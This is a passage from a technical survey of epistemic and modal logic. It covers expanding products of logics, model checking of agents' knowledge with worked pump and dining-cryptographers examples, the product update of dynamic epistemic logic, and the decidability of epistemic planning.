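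Kruskal's tree theorem guarantees that the search ends. In every infinite sequence of finite trees with finitely many labels, some tree fits inside a later one, so no branch can go on forever. But the theorem gives no practical limit on how long a branch may become. Chopoghloo, Fernández-Duque and colleagues (2026) point out in *Completeness and Incompleteness for Expanding Gödel-Löb Logics* that no algorithm decides these logics in primitive recursive time.

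This method produces no axioms. Gabelaia and colleagues asked when left commutativity and the Church–Rosser axiom are enough to axiomatize expanding products of this kind. Two decades later, Chopoghloo and colleagues answered part of the question for products whose vertical logic is GL. The two axioms are enough if the horizontal logic is K4 or GL, but not if it is Grz (a reflexive relative of GL) or any logic between K4.3 and Grz.3, the counterpart of Grz for linear orders.

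Shehtman and Shkatov (2026) found in *Some prospects for semiproducts and products of modal logics* that the same two axioms can also fail in simpler cases, for example when the horizontal logic is K45 (KD45 without D) and the vertical one is S5. In a K45 frame, every world accessible from some world is accessible from itself. In an expanding product, this also applies to objects that first appear in such a world, but the two axioms do not guarantee it.

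They also identify much better-behaved cases. If no path in the horizontal frame is longer than some fixed number of steps, as in a process with a fixed deadline, then finitely many atoms yield only finitely many formulas up to equivalence, in both the full and the expanding product with S5. Such a product has the finite model property, and is decidable if it has a finite axiom system.

Artale, Hampson and colleagues (2025), in *Decidability in First-Order Modal Logic with Non-Rigid Constants and Definite Descriptions*, compare constant and expanding domains for first-order languages. Their languages contain non-rigid descriptions such as "the winner" and apply modal operators only to formulas with at most one free variable. For several S5 agents, validity in the one-variable language has the same complexity as in S5 × S5. Common knowledge and □ require an operator for "after any number of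 steps", and adding one makes the logic undecidable with constant domains. With expanding domains, the logic is decidable on frames without infinite ascending chains, but Ackermann-hard. Artale and colleagues leave open whether expanding domains also make global consequence decidable for several K operators.

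## Checking what agents know in a finite system

An engineer who has designed a protocol usually needs to know whether a formula is true in her system, rather than whether it is valid in all systems. She can find out by *model checking*, in which a program takes a finite description of the system and a formula, and returns "yes" or "no". If the result is "no", the program can often also produce a counterexample, such as a run on which the formula is false.

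The description lists the system's states, marks one as initial, and gives the *transitions*, the steps from each state to its possible next states. It also specifies what each agent observes in each state. A run is an infinite path along the transitions from the initial state, so even a few states can give infinitely many runs.

*Revisiting satisfiability and model-checking for CTLK with synchrony and perfect recall* (2008) studies CTL with added knowledge operators. CTL is a temporal logic in which "on every run from here" or "on some run from here" precedes each temporal operator. For synchronous agents with perfect recall, no algorithm can decide which formulas of the extended logic are satisfiable, but the paper gives an algorithm for checking whether a formula holds in a given finite system.

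### Three readings of "Ann knows"

What Ann knows depends on how much she remembers of what she has observed. Suppose a pump is sound at first and may crack at any time. One moment after it cracks, a warning light comes on for one moment and then goes off for good. Ann sees only the light.

```
       ↺                                                                     ↺
[0: sound, off] ---> [1: cracked, off] ---> [2: cracked, on] ---> [3: cracked, off]
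```

There are three common readings of K_a, which correspond to three choices of Ann's local state:

- *Current observation.* Ann considers possible every reachable state in which the light looks as it does now.
- *Observation and clock.* She also knows the time, so she considers only states that the pump can be in at that time.
- *Perfect recall.* She remembers everything she has observed and when, so she considers only states that fit the whole sequence.

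For the run in which the pump cracks at time 1, the table lists the states that Ann considers possible and whether the formula "Ann knows whether the light has come on yet" is true. The light has come on in states 2 and 3 but not in states 0 and 1.

| Time | Actual state | Current observation | Observation and clock | Perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 3: false | 0: true | 0: true |
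| 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 3: false | 0, 1: true | 0, 1: true |
| 2 | 2 | 2: true | 2: true | 2: true |
| 3 | 3 | 0, 1, 3: false | 0, 1, 3: false | 3: true |

At time 1 the clock is enough, because the light cannot come on before time 2. At time 3 Ann needs to remember that she saw the light.

The model checker's result can therefore depend on the reading. The formula □(cracked → ◇K_a cracked) means that whenever the pump is cracked, Ann knows it then or later. It is true with perfect recall and false with the other two readings. The run in the table is a counterexample, because from time 3 on the pump is cracked but Ann never knows it again.

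The first reading suits a simple controller that reacts to its present input, and perfect recall suits an eavesdropper who may record everything. An agent with a fixed amount of memory needs no separate reading because, as *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2024) explains, we can make her memory part of the system's state and let her observe it.

### Tracking the states an agent considers possible

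Perfect recall seems to require the algorithm to store ever longer histories. But Barrière, Maubert and colleagues (2019), in *Reasoning about Changes of Observational Power in Logics of Knowledge and Time*, describe the standard way to avoid this. It is enough to store the current state and the set of states that the agent considers possible, which we can update as follows:

1. Start with the set that contains only the initial state.
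2. After each step, collect all the states to which a transition leads from some state in the set.
3. Keep those in which the agent would observe what she now actually observes.

For the run in the table, Ann's set starts as {0}. From state 0 the pump can go to 0 or 1. The light is off in both, so when she sees no light her set becomes {0, 1}. From these states the pump can go to 0, 1 or 2. When the light comes on, only 2 remains. The pump must then go to 3, so her last set is {3}.

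To check a formula, we build a new system whose states are pairs of a pump state and a set. Only five pairs can occur:

(0, {0}), (0, {0, 1}), (1, {0, 1}), (2, {2}), (3, {3})

K_a φ is true at a pair (s, X) exactly if φ is true at (t, X) for every t in X. So K_a cracked is true at the last two pairs and false at the others. From (1, {0, 1}) the only next pair is (2, {2}), so □(cracked → ◇K_a cracked) is true. Once we know where K_a cracked is true, we can treat it as an atom and check the rest of the formula with an ordinary model checker for temporal logic.

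With n states there are at most n · 2^n pairs, which is 64 for the pump. The algorithm can generate pairs as it needs them instead of storing them all. If Ann has perfect recall but no clock, step 3 must also add every state that the system can reach without changing what she sees.

The same sets can be computed while the system is running, and Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, uses them to build monitors. A monitor for the pump would update Ann's set after each observation and raise an alarm once every state in it is cracked. Bollig also treats the opposite requirement, *opacity*, which is that an observer must never come to know that some secret event has happened.

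Formulas about the past require larger sets. Suppose somebody may repair the pump without Ann noticing. Two histories that look the same to her can both end in state 0, although the pump has cracked in only one of them. To check whether she knows that it has cracked at some time, we must store with each possible state whether the pump cracked in the history leading to it.

Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past* that if no formula nests one agent's knowledge inside another's, model checking with synchronous perfect recall is PSPACE-complete when the temporal operators refer only to the future. Adding operators about the past makes it EXPSPACE-complete, even for one agent and formulas with a single K_a.

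### Sets of sets

Now let Bob sit in another room with a clock but no view of the light. To check K_b K_a cracked, we need to know what Ann would know in each history that Bob considers possible. At time 2 there are three:

| History | Actual state | Ann's set |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | {0, 1} |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | {0, 1} |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2 | {2} |

Bob's set must therefore contain the pairs (0, {0, 1}), (1, {0, 1}) and (2, {2}). The last pair is the only one in which Ann knows that the pump is cracked, so K_b K_a cracked is false. But Bob knows that if the light is on, Ann knows that the pump is cracked. Storing only the states 0, 1 and 2 for Bob would not be enough, because a state does not determine Ann's set. State 0 goes with {0} at time 0 and with {0, 1} later.

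The pump's 64 possible pairs allow 2^64 sets of pairs, or about 18 billion billion. Each further change of agent adds another exponential, as it does for validity. Nesting Ann's knowledge inside her own, as in K_a ¬K_a φ, doesn't add one, because she has the same set in all the histories she cannot tell apart.

We can check some nested formulas without these towers. To show that K_b K_a φ is false in a history, we only have to find a second history that Bob cannot tell from the first, and a third, where φ is false, that Ann cannot tell from the second. All three have the same length, so we can follow them side by side and store only the three current states, which gives 4³ = 64 combinations for the pump.

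In *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, Cohen and Lomuscio apply this idea to formulas built with K_a, "always so far" and "yesterday" in which ¬ stands only before atoms. Checking each such formula takes time polynomial in the number of states, however deeply the formula nests knowledge. The method does not extend to formulas like K_b ¬K_a φ, because refuting ¬K_a φ requires examining *all* the histories that Ann considers possible.

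### The cost of each reading

Besides CTL, two other temporal languages are common. LTL describes single runs with ○ and U, and CTL* freely combines these operators with "on every run" and "on some run". The table gives the results that *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* collects or proves. As before, k counts the alternations between agents, so k = 1 for K_a p and k = 2 for K_b K_a p.

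| Reading of knowledge | Operators | CTL | LTL and CTL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| current observation | K_a, C_G | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| observation and clock | K_a, C_G | in PSPACE, exact class open | PSPACE-complete |
| perfect recall | K_a, at most k alternations | (k − 1)-EXPSPACE-complete | (k − 1)-EXPSPACE-complete |
| perfect recall | K_a, C_G | undecidable | undecidable |

Here (k − 1)-EXPSPACE means that a tower of k − 1 exponentials bounds the memory needed, which gives PSPACE for k = 1 and EXPSPACE for k = 2. These bounds hold with or without a clock. The exact number of exponentials had been open for twenty years.

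In *The Complexity of Epistemic Model Checking*, Huang and van der Meyden (2011) announced that model checking for CTL with the clock reading is PSPACE-complete. Their proof turned out to show only that the problem is hard for every level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes between NP and PSPACE.

For linear time with perfect recall, model checking is undecidable if the language contains both the common knowledge operator C_G and the until operator U, but PSPACE-complete if it contains C_G without U.

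Requiring that agents do not learn tends to make validity harder to decide, but it can only make model checking easier, because it excludes some of the systems to check. For synchronous agents with perfect recall who do not learn, model checking needs only polynomial memory, even with common knowledge. Without synchrony, nobody knows whether model checking with common knowledge is decidable for such agents.

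Adding probabilities can make model checking undecidable even with a single agent. Van der Meyden and Patra (2016) prove this in *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* for very simple formulas about the probabilities the agent assigns, if it has perfect recall and temporal operators can reach arbitrarily far into the future.

### The dining cryptographers

The cryptographer David Chaum invented a protocol that has become a standard test for these methods. Three cryptographers, Ann, Bob and Carol, have had dinner, and the waiter tells them that someone has already paid. Either one of them paid or the US National Security Agency (NSA) did. They want to find out whether the NSA paid without exposing a colleague who wants to remain anonymous.

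Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only those two can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins he or she can see fell on the same side or on different sides, except that a cryptographer who paid announces the opposite. A cryptographer paid if the number of "different" announcements is odd, and the NSA paid if it is even.

If everyone tells the truth, each "different" marks a change between heads and tails as we go round the table from coin to coin. The number of changes must be even, because we end at the coin we started from. One reversed announcement makes the number of "different" announcements odd.

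Suppose Ann paid. The coin between Ann and Bob shows heads, the one between Bob and Carol tails, and the one between Carol and Ann heads. Ann sees two heads but announces "different". Bob and Carol each see one head and one tail and truthfully announce "different". With three such announcements, everyone knows that a cryptographer paid. Bob cannot see the coin between Carol and Ann, so he has to consider two cases:

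| Coin between Carol and Ann | Ann sees | Carol sees | Who reversed the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads, heads | tails, heads | Ann |
| tails | heads, tails | tails, tails | Carol |

This works however the coins fall. If the hidden coin had landed the other way, the truthful announcements for Ann and Carol would both change, so the same announcements would mean that the one who told the truth had instead reversed it. Before the announcements, Bob considers six states possible, since the hidden coin has two sides and Ann, Carol or the NSA may have paid. Afterwards two remain, one in which Ann paid and one in which Carol did.

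An outsider who hears the announcements sees none of the coins. With eight outcomes for the coins and four possible payers, there are 32 initial states. In six of them, all three cryptographers announce "different", and each cryptographer is the payer in two of those six. So an outsider who hears "different" three times learns that a cryptographer paid but not which one.

For Bob, the property to check after the announcements is:

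¬paid_b → K_b ¬(paid_a ∨ paid_c) ∨ (K_b(paid_a ∨ paid_c) ∧ ¬K_b paid_a ∧ ¬K_b paid_c)

If Bob did not pay, he either knows that neither colleague paid, or knows that one of them did without knowing which. The formula concerns only what Bob can rule out, so it would still be true if the hidden coin were biased and he thought one colleague was much more likely to have paid than the other. It also does not cover what two people can learn by working together. If Bob paid, Ann and Carol can see all three coins between them, so they have distributed knowledge that he did.

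van der Meyden and Su (2004), in *Symbolic Model Checking the Knowledge of the Dining Cryptographers*, verified the protocol automatically for an agent with synchronous perfect recall. They argue that earlier methods for checking security protocols could not do so, because its secrecy depends on what information the messages carry.

### Tools and their limits

The main tools are MCK and MCMAS. MCMAS implements the reading by current observation, while MCK also supports the clock reading and perfect recall with or without a clock. Users describe a system as a short program with variables, and m yes-or-no variables can give 2^m states. To avoid listing these states one by one, both tools represent a set of states by a Boolean formula that is true of exactly those states, and store the formula as an *ordered binary decision diagram*.

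Such a diagram is a graph that tests the variables in a fixed order and merges identical parts. For a given order, each set has exactly one diagram, so it is easy to tell whether two sets are the same. Lomuscio and Penczek (2007) report in *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics* that this made it possible to check the protocol for eight cryptographers, which has about 10^36 states.

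Running times still grow quickly. *Optimizing Epistemic Model Checking using Conditional Independence* (2016) reports experiments in which model checking took 2,775 seconds for twelve cryptographers. An optimisation that exploits independence between the variables reduced this to 0.05 seconds, and handled a hundred cryptographers in 9.69 seconds.

*Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden, 2025) applies MCK with the clock reading to harder protocols, in which agents must agree on a value although some of them may crash. The surviving agents must all decide in the same round, which requires common knowledge among them, as in the coordinated attack problem. In the FloodSet protocol, every agent repeatedly broadcasts all the values it has seen. If up to t agents may crash, agents in the textbook version decide after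 t + 1 rounds.

Checks with MCK showed that this is sometimes later than necessary. With three agents, of whom two may crash, the survivors have the common knowledge they need after two rounds instead of three. A value can remain unknown to some survivors only if a different agent crashes in each round. If two of the three agents survive, at most one has crashed, so after two rounds the survivors have seen the same values. Alpturer and colleagues later proved the corresponding result for any number of agents.

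With a limit of ten minutes per run, they obtained these times for FloodSet and for a variant in which each agent also counts the messages it receives:

| Agents | Possible crashes | FloodSet | With message count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 s | 0.5 s |
| 4 | 4 | 3.3 s | 27.7 s |
| 5 | 5 | 72 s | over 10 min |
| 6 | 1 | 73 s | over 10 min |
| 6 | 2 | over 10 min | over 10 min |

Counting the messages it receives can let an agent decide earlier, because an agent that receives only its own message knows that it is the sole survivor. But one extra variable per agent is enough to make a system of five agents too large to check. In earlier tests, some runs went on for up to two days without finishing. Alpturer and colleagues explain that decision diagrams tend to work only up to 100 to 200 yes-or-no variables.

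MCK can also derive the decision rule. The user writes "decide when you know that the survivors have common knowledge of a value", and the tool replaces this condition with a test on the agent's own variables. For four agents and four possible crashes in FloodSet, the derivation took 340 seconds, about a hundred times as long as checking a given rule. Alpturer and colleagues therefore suggest generating a rule for a few agents, testing it on slightly larger systems, and proving by hand that it works for any number of agents.

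## Updating knowledge by events: the product update

*Dynamic epistemic logic* takes a Kripke model of one moment and a description of one event, and computes the model for the moment after it. This requires less initial input than model checking, where the engineer has to write down every transition of the system and every observation before checking what Ann knows about the pump.

### Announcements remove worlds

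The simplest event is a public announcement, in which everyone openly hears a true statement. Jan Plaza proposed in 1989 to represent it by removing worlds, and van Ditmarsch dates the logics that update models from his paper. When someone announces φ, we delete every world where φ is false. The remaining worlds keep their atoms and the links among them. Writing M|φ for the smaller model, we can add an operator for what is true afterwards:

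- M, w ⊨ [!φ]ψ exactly if φ is false at w or M|φ, w ⊨ ψ.

Nobody can truthfully announce φ where it is false, so [!φ]ψ counts as true there whatever ψ is.

People who hear something in this way do not always come to know it. If Ann has looked at the coin and tells Bob, "It shows heads, and you don't know it," the update deletes the world where the coin shows tails. Bob then knows that it shows heads, so her statement becomes false. Hintikka had only observed this effect, but the new operator lets us prove that [!φ]¬φ is valid when φ is the Moore sentence p ∧ ¬K_b p.

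### The muddy children

Three children, Ann, Bob and Carol, can see each other's foreheads but not their own. Ann and Bob have mud on their foreheads, and Carol does not. Their father says, "At least one of you is muddy." He then repeatedly asks those who know whether they are muddy to step forward. When will each child step forward?

Van Ditmarsch traces the idea to a party game described in a footnote to an 1823 edition of Rabelais. Players had their faces blackened with burnt cork, and each thought the others were laughing at someone else. The earliest printed puzzle version he found, from 1942, has three philosophers with painted faces.

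We write 110 for the world in which Ann and Bob are muddy and Carol is not. The eight worlds are the corners of a cube:

```
       011 --------- 111
      / |           / |
   010 --------- 110  |
    |   |         |   |
    |  001 -------|- 101
    | /           | /
   000 --------- 100
```

Ann cannot see her own forehead, so her links are the horizontal edges, along which the first digit changes. Bob's are the vertical edges and Carol's the slanting ones. We treat the children's reactions as announcements too, as *Inferentialist Public Announcement Logic* (2024) does. If nobody steps forward, this amounts to announcing that no child knows whether they are muddy.

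| Event | Worlds left | Ann's worlds at 110 | Bob's | Carol's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | all 8 | 110, 010 | 110, 100 | 110, 111 |
| father speaks | 7 (all but 000) | 110, 010 | 110, 100 | 110, 111 |
| nobody steps forward | 110, 101, 011, 111 | 110 | 110 | 110, 111 |
| Ann and Bob step forward | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

At the first request, a child would know whether they are muddy only in the three worlds with exactly one muddy child, who would see two clean faces. When nobody steps forward, these worlds disappear. Ann and Bob now know they are muddy, so they step forward at the second request. Once Carol sees them step forward, she knows she is clean.

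At 110, each child can already see at least one muddy face, so the father's statement does not change the possibilities each child considers. It does change what Bob would know at 010, which Ann considers possible. Bob could not have ruled out 000 there before the statement, but afterwards he would know that he is muddy, so Ann can learn something when he does not step forward.

In general, r requests without a reaction remove all worlds with at most r muddy children. If m children are muddy, they step forward at the m-th request.

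### Events that agents can mistake for one another

A public announcement looks the same to everyone, but if Ann peeks at the coin, Bob may not know that she did. Baltag, Moss and Solecki (1999), in *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions*, therefore represent the event itself by a structure much like a Kripke model. An *event model* consists of:

- a finite set of possible events;
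- for each agent, a relation that links an event to the events she cannot rule out when it happens;
- for each event e, a *precondition* pre(e), a formula that is true at exactly the worlds where e can happen.

The *product update* combines a Kripke model with an event model as follows:

1. The new worlds are the pairs (w, e) in which pre(e) is true at w.
2. Agent a's relation leads from (w, e) to (v, f) exactly if it leads from w to v in the Kripke model and from e to f in the event model.
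3. An atom is true at (w, e) exactly if it was true at w.

Rule 2 treats an agent's uncertainty about the world as independent of her uncertainty about the event, except that a world and an event can be paired only if the event's precondition holds at that world. Because of rule 3, events change only what agents know. To describe someone turning the coin over, we would add *postconditions*, which specify how an event changes the truth values of atoms. A public announcement of φ is an event model with a single event, which has precondition φ and is related only to itself for every agent.

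### A secret look at the coin

Neither Ann nor Bob has seen the coin, so both link world u (heads) with world v (tails). The coin actually shows heads. Bob turns away for a moment and knows that Ann may use it to look. There are three possible events: Ann sees heads (H), she sees tails (T), or she does not look (N). Ann can tell all three apart, while Bob links each of them to all three. The two worlds and three events give six pairs, and the preconditions leave four:

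| | H (precondition: heads) | T (precondition: ¬heads) | N (precondition: a tautology) |
|---|---|---|---|
| u (heads) | (u, H) | – | (u, N) |
| v (tails) | – | (v, T) | (v, N) |

Ann could not tell u from v before, and N is linked to itself, so she links (u, N) with (v, N). She links each of (u, H) and (v, T) only to itself. Bob links all four pairs with one another. The product update therefore gives the same four-world model that we built by hand when we introduced the coin example.

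Suppose Ann looks, so that (u, H) is the new actual world. She knows that the coin shows heads and that Bob does not know this. Bob no longer knows that Ann is ignorant, so he has lost knowledge although he has seen nothing new. If Ann does not look, the actual world is (u, N). She is as ignorant about the coin as before, but Bob knows exactly what he knows at (u, H).

If Bob watches Ann look, we leave out N. Only (u, H) and (v, T) survive, which gives our original two-world model.

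Bob may also suspect nothing. His relation then leads from every event only to N. At (u, H) he considers only (u, N) and (v, N) possible, so he wrongly believes that Ann does not know how the coin lies. If she announces that she does know, the update deletes both worlds. Bob then has no accessible world left, so he believes every sentence, including contradictions. Baltag and colleagues find the same anomaly with a child who sleeps through a conversation.

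Updates can break axiom D, because they may delete every world that an agent considers possible. If the agent's relation between worlds and relation between events are both reflexive, so is the relation between the surviving pairs, and the same holds for symmetry, transitivity and the Euclidean property. S5 knowledge therefore remains S5, but KD45 belief may need repair after an update.

### How this differs from a product of frames

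In a product update, an agent's link follows her relation in both coordinates at once, whereas each link in a product frame changes one coordinate and keeps the other fixed. Bob's link from (u, H) to (v, T) changes the side of the coin and the event in a single step. A product frame would need two steps, by way of (v, H) or (u, T), but neither pair exists here, because Ann cannot see heads when the coin shows tails, or tails when it shows heads. Bob's link from (u, H) to (u, N) changes only the event, but it still follows his relation in the first coordinate, through his loop at u.

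In a product of a time line with a set of runs, time is one of the coordinates. In a product update, the second coordinate instead records which event has just happened, and time passes when we replace one model with the next.

### Reduction axioms

Let [e]φ mean that φ is true after event e if e can happen. The axioms for this operator reduce what is true after an event to what is true before it:

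- [e]p ↔ (pre(e) → p)
- [e]¬φ ↔ (pre(e) → ¬[e]φ)
- [e](φ ∧ ψ) ↔ ([e]φ ∧ [e]ψ)
- [e]K_a φ ↔ (pre(e) → (K_a [f₁]φ ∧ … ∧ K_a [fₙ]φ)), where f₁, …, fₙ are all the events to which a's relation leads from e.

The last axiom follows from rule 2. The worlds that a considers possible at (w, e) are the surviving pairs (v, f) with v accessible from w and f accessible from e. So φ is true at all of them exactly when, for each f accessible from e, a already knew that φ would be true after f.

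For example, we can use the axioms to find out when Bob knows that the coin shows heads after Ann has seen it. He cannot rule out any of the three events, so [H]K_b heads is equivalent to

heads → (K_b [H]heads ∧ K_b [T]heads ∧ K_b [N]heads).

By the first axiom, [H]heads is valid, and [T]heads and [N]heads are equivalent to heads. The whole formula therefore reduces to heads → K_b heads, so Bob learns nothing about the coin from Ann's secret look. When H occurs, Ann considers only H possible, so [H]K_a heads reduces to heads → K_a [H]heads, which is valid.

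For a public announcement, the axiom for knowledge becomes [!φ]K_a ψ ↔ (φ → K_a [!φ]ψ). Its two directions resemble KT2 and KT5, the axioms for perfect recall and no learning in synchronous systems. Agents can still learn from announcements, because [!φ]ψ is automatically true at the worlds the announcement deletes.

We can apply the axioms repeatedly to push every event operator inwards until it stands in front of an atom, where the first axiom removes it. Every formula with event operators is therefore equivalent to one without them. A complete axiom system or decision procedure for ordinary epistemic logic then also works for the logic with events.

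The resulting formulas can be much longer, because each K_b after event H produces three copies of what follows it. A formula with ten nested occurrences of K_b can end up with 3^10 = 59,049 copies of its innermost part. Hoshi (2009) points out in *Epistemic Dynamics and Protocol Information* that the event models must also be finite, because otherwise the axiom for knowledge would contain an infinite conjunction.

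### Common knowledge after an event

There is no such axiom for common knowledge. The obvious candidate, [!φ]C_G ψ ↔ (φ → C_G [!φ]ψ), fails in a model with three worlds:

```
w: p, q  ------ a ------  x: p  ------ b ------  y: q
```

Announcing q deletes x, which cuts the chain. Afterwards p is common knowledge at w, so [!q]C_G p is true at w before the announcement. But C_G [!q]p is false at w, because y is reachable from w and p is false at y. To determine beforehand what will be common knowledge, we must consider only chains whose worlds all survive the announcement, and C_G cannot express this restriction.

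Baltag and colleagues prove that, once the language contains common knowledge, formulas with announcements can express things that no formula without them can, so the problem is not just a missing axiom. Their later paper, *Logics for Epistemic Actions* (2022), adds that private announcements are more expressive than public ones.

One way out is a stronger operator, *relativised* common knowledge. C_G(φ, ψ) means that ψ is true at every world that a chain of links can reach through φ-worlds alone. With this operator we can again reduce public announcements:

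[!φ]C_G(χ, ψ) ↔ (φ → C_G(φ ∧ [!φ]χ, [!φ]ψ))

*Automating Public Announcement Logic with Relativized Common Knowledge* (2021) translates this logic into higher-order logic, so that general theorem provers can work with it.

Baltag and colleagues instead keep C_G and add a rule of inference. The rule extends the induction rule for common knowledge by using a separate formula χ_f for each event f that can be reached from e by following the relations of agents in G. Suppose that χ_f → [f]ψ is provable for each of these events, and that χ_f ∧ pre(f) → K_a χ_g is provable whenever the relation of an agent a in G leads from f to g. Then χ_e → [e]C_G ψ is also provable. The resulting system is complete and decidable, even though we cannot eliminate its event operators.

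### Which histories updates can generate

If we keep all the models from a series of updates, they form a forest. Each initial world is a root, and each surviving pair (w, e) branches from w. A *protocol* specifies which sequences of events may occur. A node of the forest is a history, such as "the coin shows heads, Ann looks, Ann tells Bob", and agents' links connect histories. Logics of knowledge and time describe structures of this kind.

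Johan van Benthem, Jelle Gerbrandy, Tomohiro Hoshi and Eric Pacuit asked in *Merging frameworks for interaction* which forests arise in this way. Write he for the history h followed by the event e. If the same protocol applies at every initial world, the forest satisfies five conditions:

1. *Propositional stability*: the same atoms are true at h and he.
2. *Synchrony*: if a cannot tell h from h′, then h and h′ have the same length.
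3. *Perfect recall*: if a cannot tell he from h′e′, then a cannot tell h from h′.
4. *Uniform no miracles*: suppose that a cannot tell h from h′, and that somewhere in the forest a cannot tell a history ending in e from one ending in e′. Then a cannot tell he from h′e′ either, if both exist.
5. *Bisimulation invariance*: if h and h′ are bisimilar and e can follow h, then e can follow h′.

Two histories are *bisimilar* if the same atoms are true at both and, whenever either is linked to a history for some agent, the other is linked for the same agent to a history bisimilar to that one. The same formulas of epistemic logic are then true at both. Since preconditions are such formulas, an event that can follow one of the histories can also follow the other.

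Conversely, a forest that satisfies all five conditions comes from some Kripke model and protocol, provided that for each length n, each event can follow only finitely many histories of that length (the *finiteness assumption*). Without this assumption, there may be no single finite formula to serve as the event's precondition. If different initial worlds may have different protocols, the forests that arise are exactly those that satisfy conditions 1 to 4, and the finiteness assumption is not needed.

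To prove the converse, we link e to e′ for agent a at a given level if the agent cannot tell some history ending in e from some history ending in e′. The product update then reproduces the original links, because perfect recall ensures that it omits none and uniform no miracles ensures that it adds none.

Uniform no miracles is weaker than no learning. Before Ann looks at the coin, she cannot tell u from v, and afterwards she can tell (u, H) from (v, T). She has learned something, but this is not a miracle, because she can distinguish seeing heads from seeing tails. It would be a miracle if she could tell the worlds apart after two events that looked the same to her. The theorem thus describes the agents that product updates presuppose. They always know how many events have happened, never forget, and learn only by observing events, which excludes someone who falls asleep and loses count.

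Protocols can also forbid true announcements. For example, the muddy children may say only whether they know their own state. If Ann could tell Bob "You are muddy", there would be no puzzle. Under such a protocol, φ can be true even though no one can announce it, so the usual reduction axioms fail. Hoshi gives a complete axiom system for public announcements under protocols and proves that the logic is decidable.

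The connection with temporal logic is useful in practice. *Connecting dynamic epistemic and temporal epistemic logics* (van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Ruan, 2011) shows how to turn a Kripke model and a formula with events into an interpreted system, so that temporal model checkers can evaluate the formula. The paper also reports an earlier test with a riddle in which one person knows the sum of two numbers, another knows their product, and both work out the numbers from each other's remarks. The checker DEMO, which updates models directly, took 1,864 seconds, while a temporal checker that uses decision diagrams took 90 seconds.

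### Models that grow

Public announcements can only shrink a model, but other events can enlarge it. In one scenario from Baltag and colleagues, Ann and Bob whisper to each other that they do not know whether they are muddy. Carol is pretending to be asleep and suspects that they whispered, while they think she noticed nothing. The event model has four events. Two involve whispering and can happen only in the five of the seven worlds where the whisper is truthful, and the other two can happen in any world. One update therefore turns seven worlds into 2 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 24.

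Some of this growth is harmless. If Ann gets a second chance to look at the coin, the four worlds become eight. But it makes no difference to anyone's knowledge whether she looked once or twice, so we can merge bisimilar worlds and return to four.

In *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning*, Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023) use product updates to compute the chain of possibilities in the coordinated attack problem. Each message that arrives adds a world to the chain, and no two worlds are bisimilar, so every further message leads to a new model.

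### Planning what people will know

An *epistemic planning* task consists of an initial Kripke model with its actual world, a finite set of actions, and a goal formula. Each action is an event model with one event marked as the one that really happens. A plan is a sequence of these actions that makes the goal true. Suppose the goal is that Ann and Bob both believe that the coin shows heads, but neither believes that the other does. If we can tell each of them without the other suspecting anything, one plan is to tell Ann and then Bob.

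Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen proved in 2011 that no algorithm can decide whether a plan exists. They encoded Turing machines using three agents and fact-changing actions, such as writing a symbol on a tape. Aucher and Bolander showed in *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning* that two S5 agents are enough, even if actions change only what the agents know.

Aucher and Bolander's proof uses two-counter machines. For a single agent without introspection, a chain of worlds represents each counter's value, and another chain represents the number of the next instruction. To add one to a counter, an action uses an event model in which two events have preconditions that hold at the second-to-last world. The update turns that world into two, one after the other, so the chain becomes longer. To subtract one, an action deletes the last world. The goal is to reach the instruction "halt",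 so a plan exists if and only if the machine halts. For two S5 agents, the proof replaces each world of a chain with a small group of worlds.

With one agent, planning is undecidable for S4 but decidable for S5 and K45. In S5 and K45, the agent has both positive and negative introspection, so every formula about her knowledge is equivalent to one without nested operators. With finitely many atoms, there are then only finitely many models up to bisimulation, and an algorithm can search them all.

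### Restrictions that make planning decidable

One can try to restrict the preconditions. Their *depth* is the largest number of nested knowledge operators, so "Ann knows that Bob knows p" has depth 2. For several agents, the results are:

| Depth of preconditions | Changes of fact | Existence of a plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | PSPACE-complete |
| 0 | depend only on facts | decidable |
| 1 | none | undecidable |
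| 1 | depend only on facts | undecidable |
| 2 | none | undecidable |

The third line was open until Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, settled it. (For the fourth line, a table by Burigana and colleagues has "decidable", but their own introduction and Achilleos both describe the case as undecidable.)

Achilleos encodes Post's correspondence problem, which is to decide whether pairs of strings from a finite list can be arranged, with repetitions allowed, so that the upper and lower strings spell the same word. For example, if the pairs are 0 over 01 and 11 over 1, the first followed by the second gives 011 on both lines. No algorithm solves every instance of the problem. In the planning task, the first actions build two paths of worlds, one for each line. Later actions remove matching symbols from the ends of the paths, and the plan succeeds if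 nothing is left. Each precondition depends only on the worlds next to a given one, so depth 1 is enough.

This leaves little room for restrictions on depth. Preconditions of depth 0 cannot express that Ann must know a password before she can tell it to Bob. If we keep depth 0 and exclude changes of fact, we can make planning easier by also restricting the shape of the event models. For example, planning is then NP-complete when every action is a public announcement.

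Burigana and colleagues restrict the agents' knowledge instead. They require K_a K_b φ → K_b K_a φ for all agents a and b, which is the commutativity law of product frames. Commuting relations made validity harder to decide when one of them was time, but here they make planning decidable, even with preconditions of any depth and actions that change facts. With n agents, any world that a chain of links can reach is at most n steps away, so there are only finitely many models to search once we merge bisimilar worlds.

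The law suits teams whose members act in full view of one another, as when Ann looks at the coin while Bob watches her. But a product update can turn a model that satisfies the law into one that does not, and Burigana and colleagues accept only plans whose updates never break the law. In the coordinated attack problem, the first message breaks it, so the algorithm stops and correctly returns that the generals cannot attain common knowledge. It would also return "no" if the goal were only for Bob to learn Ann's decision, although one delivered message achieves that.

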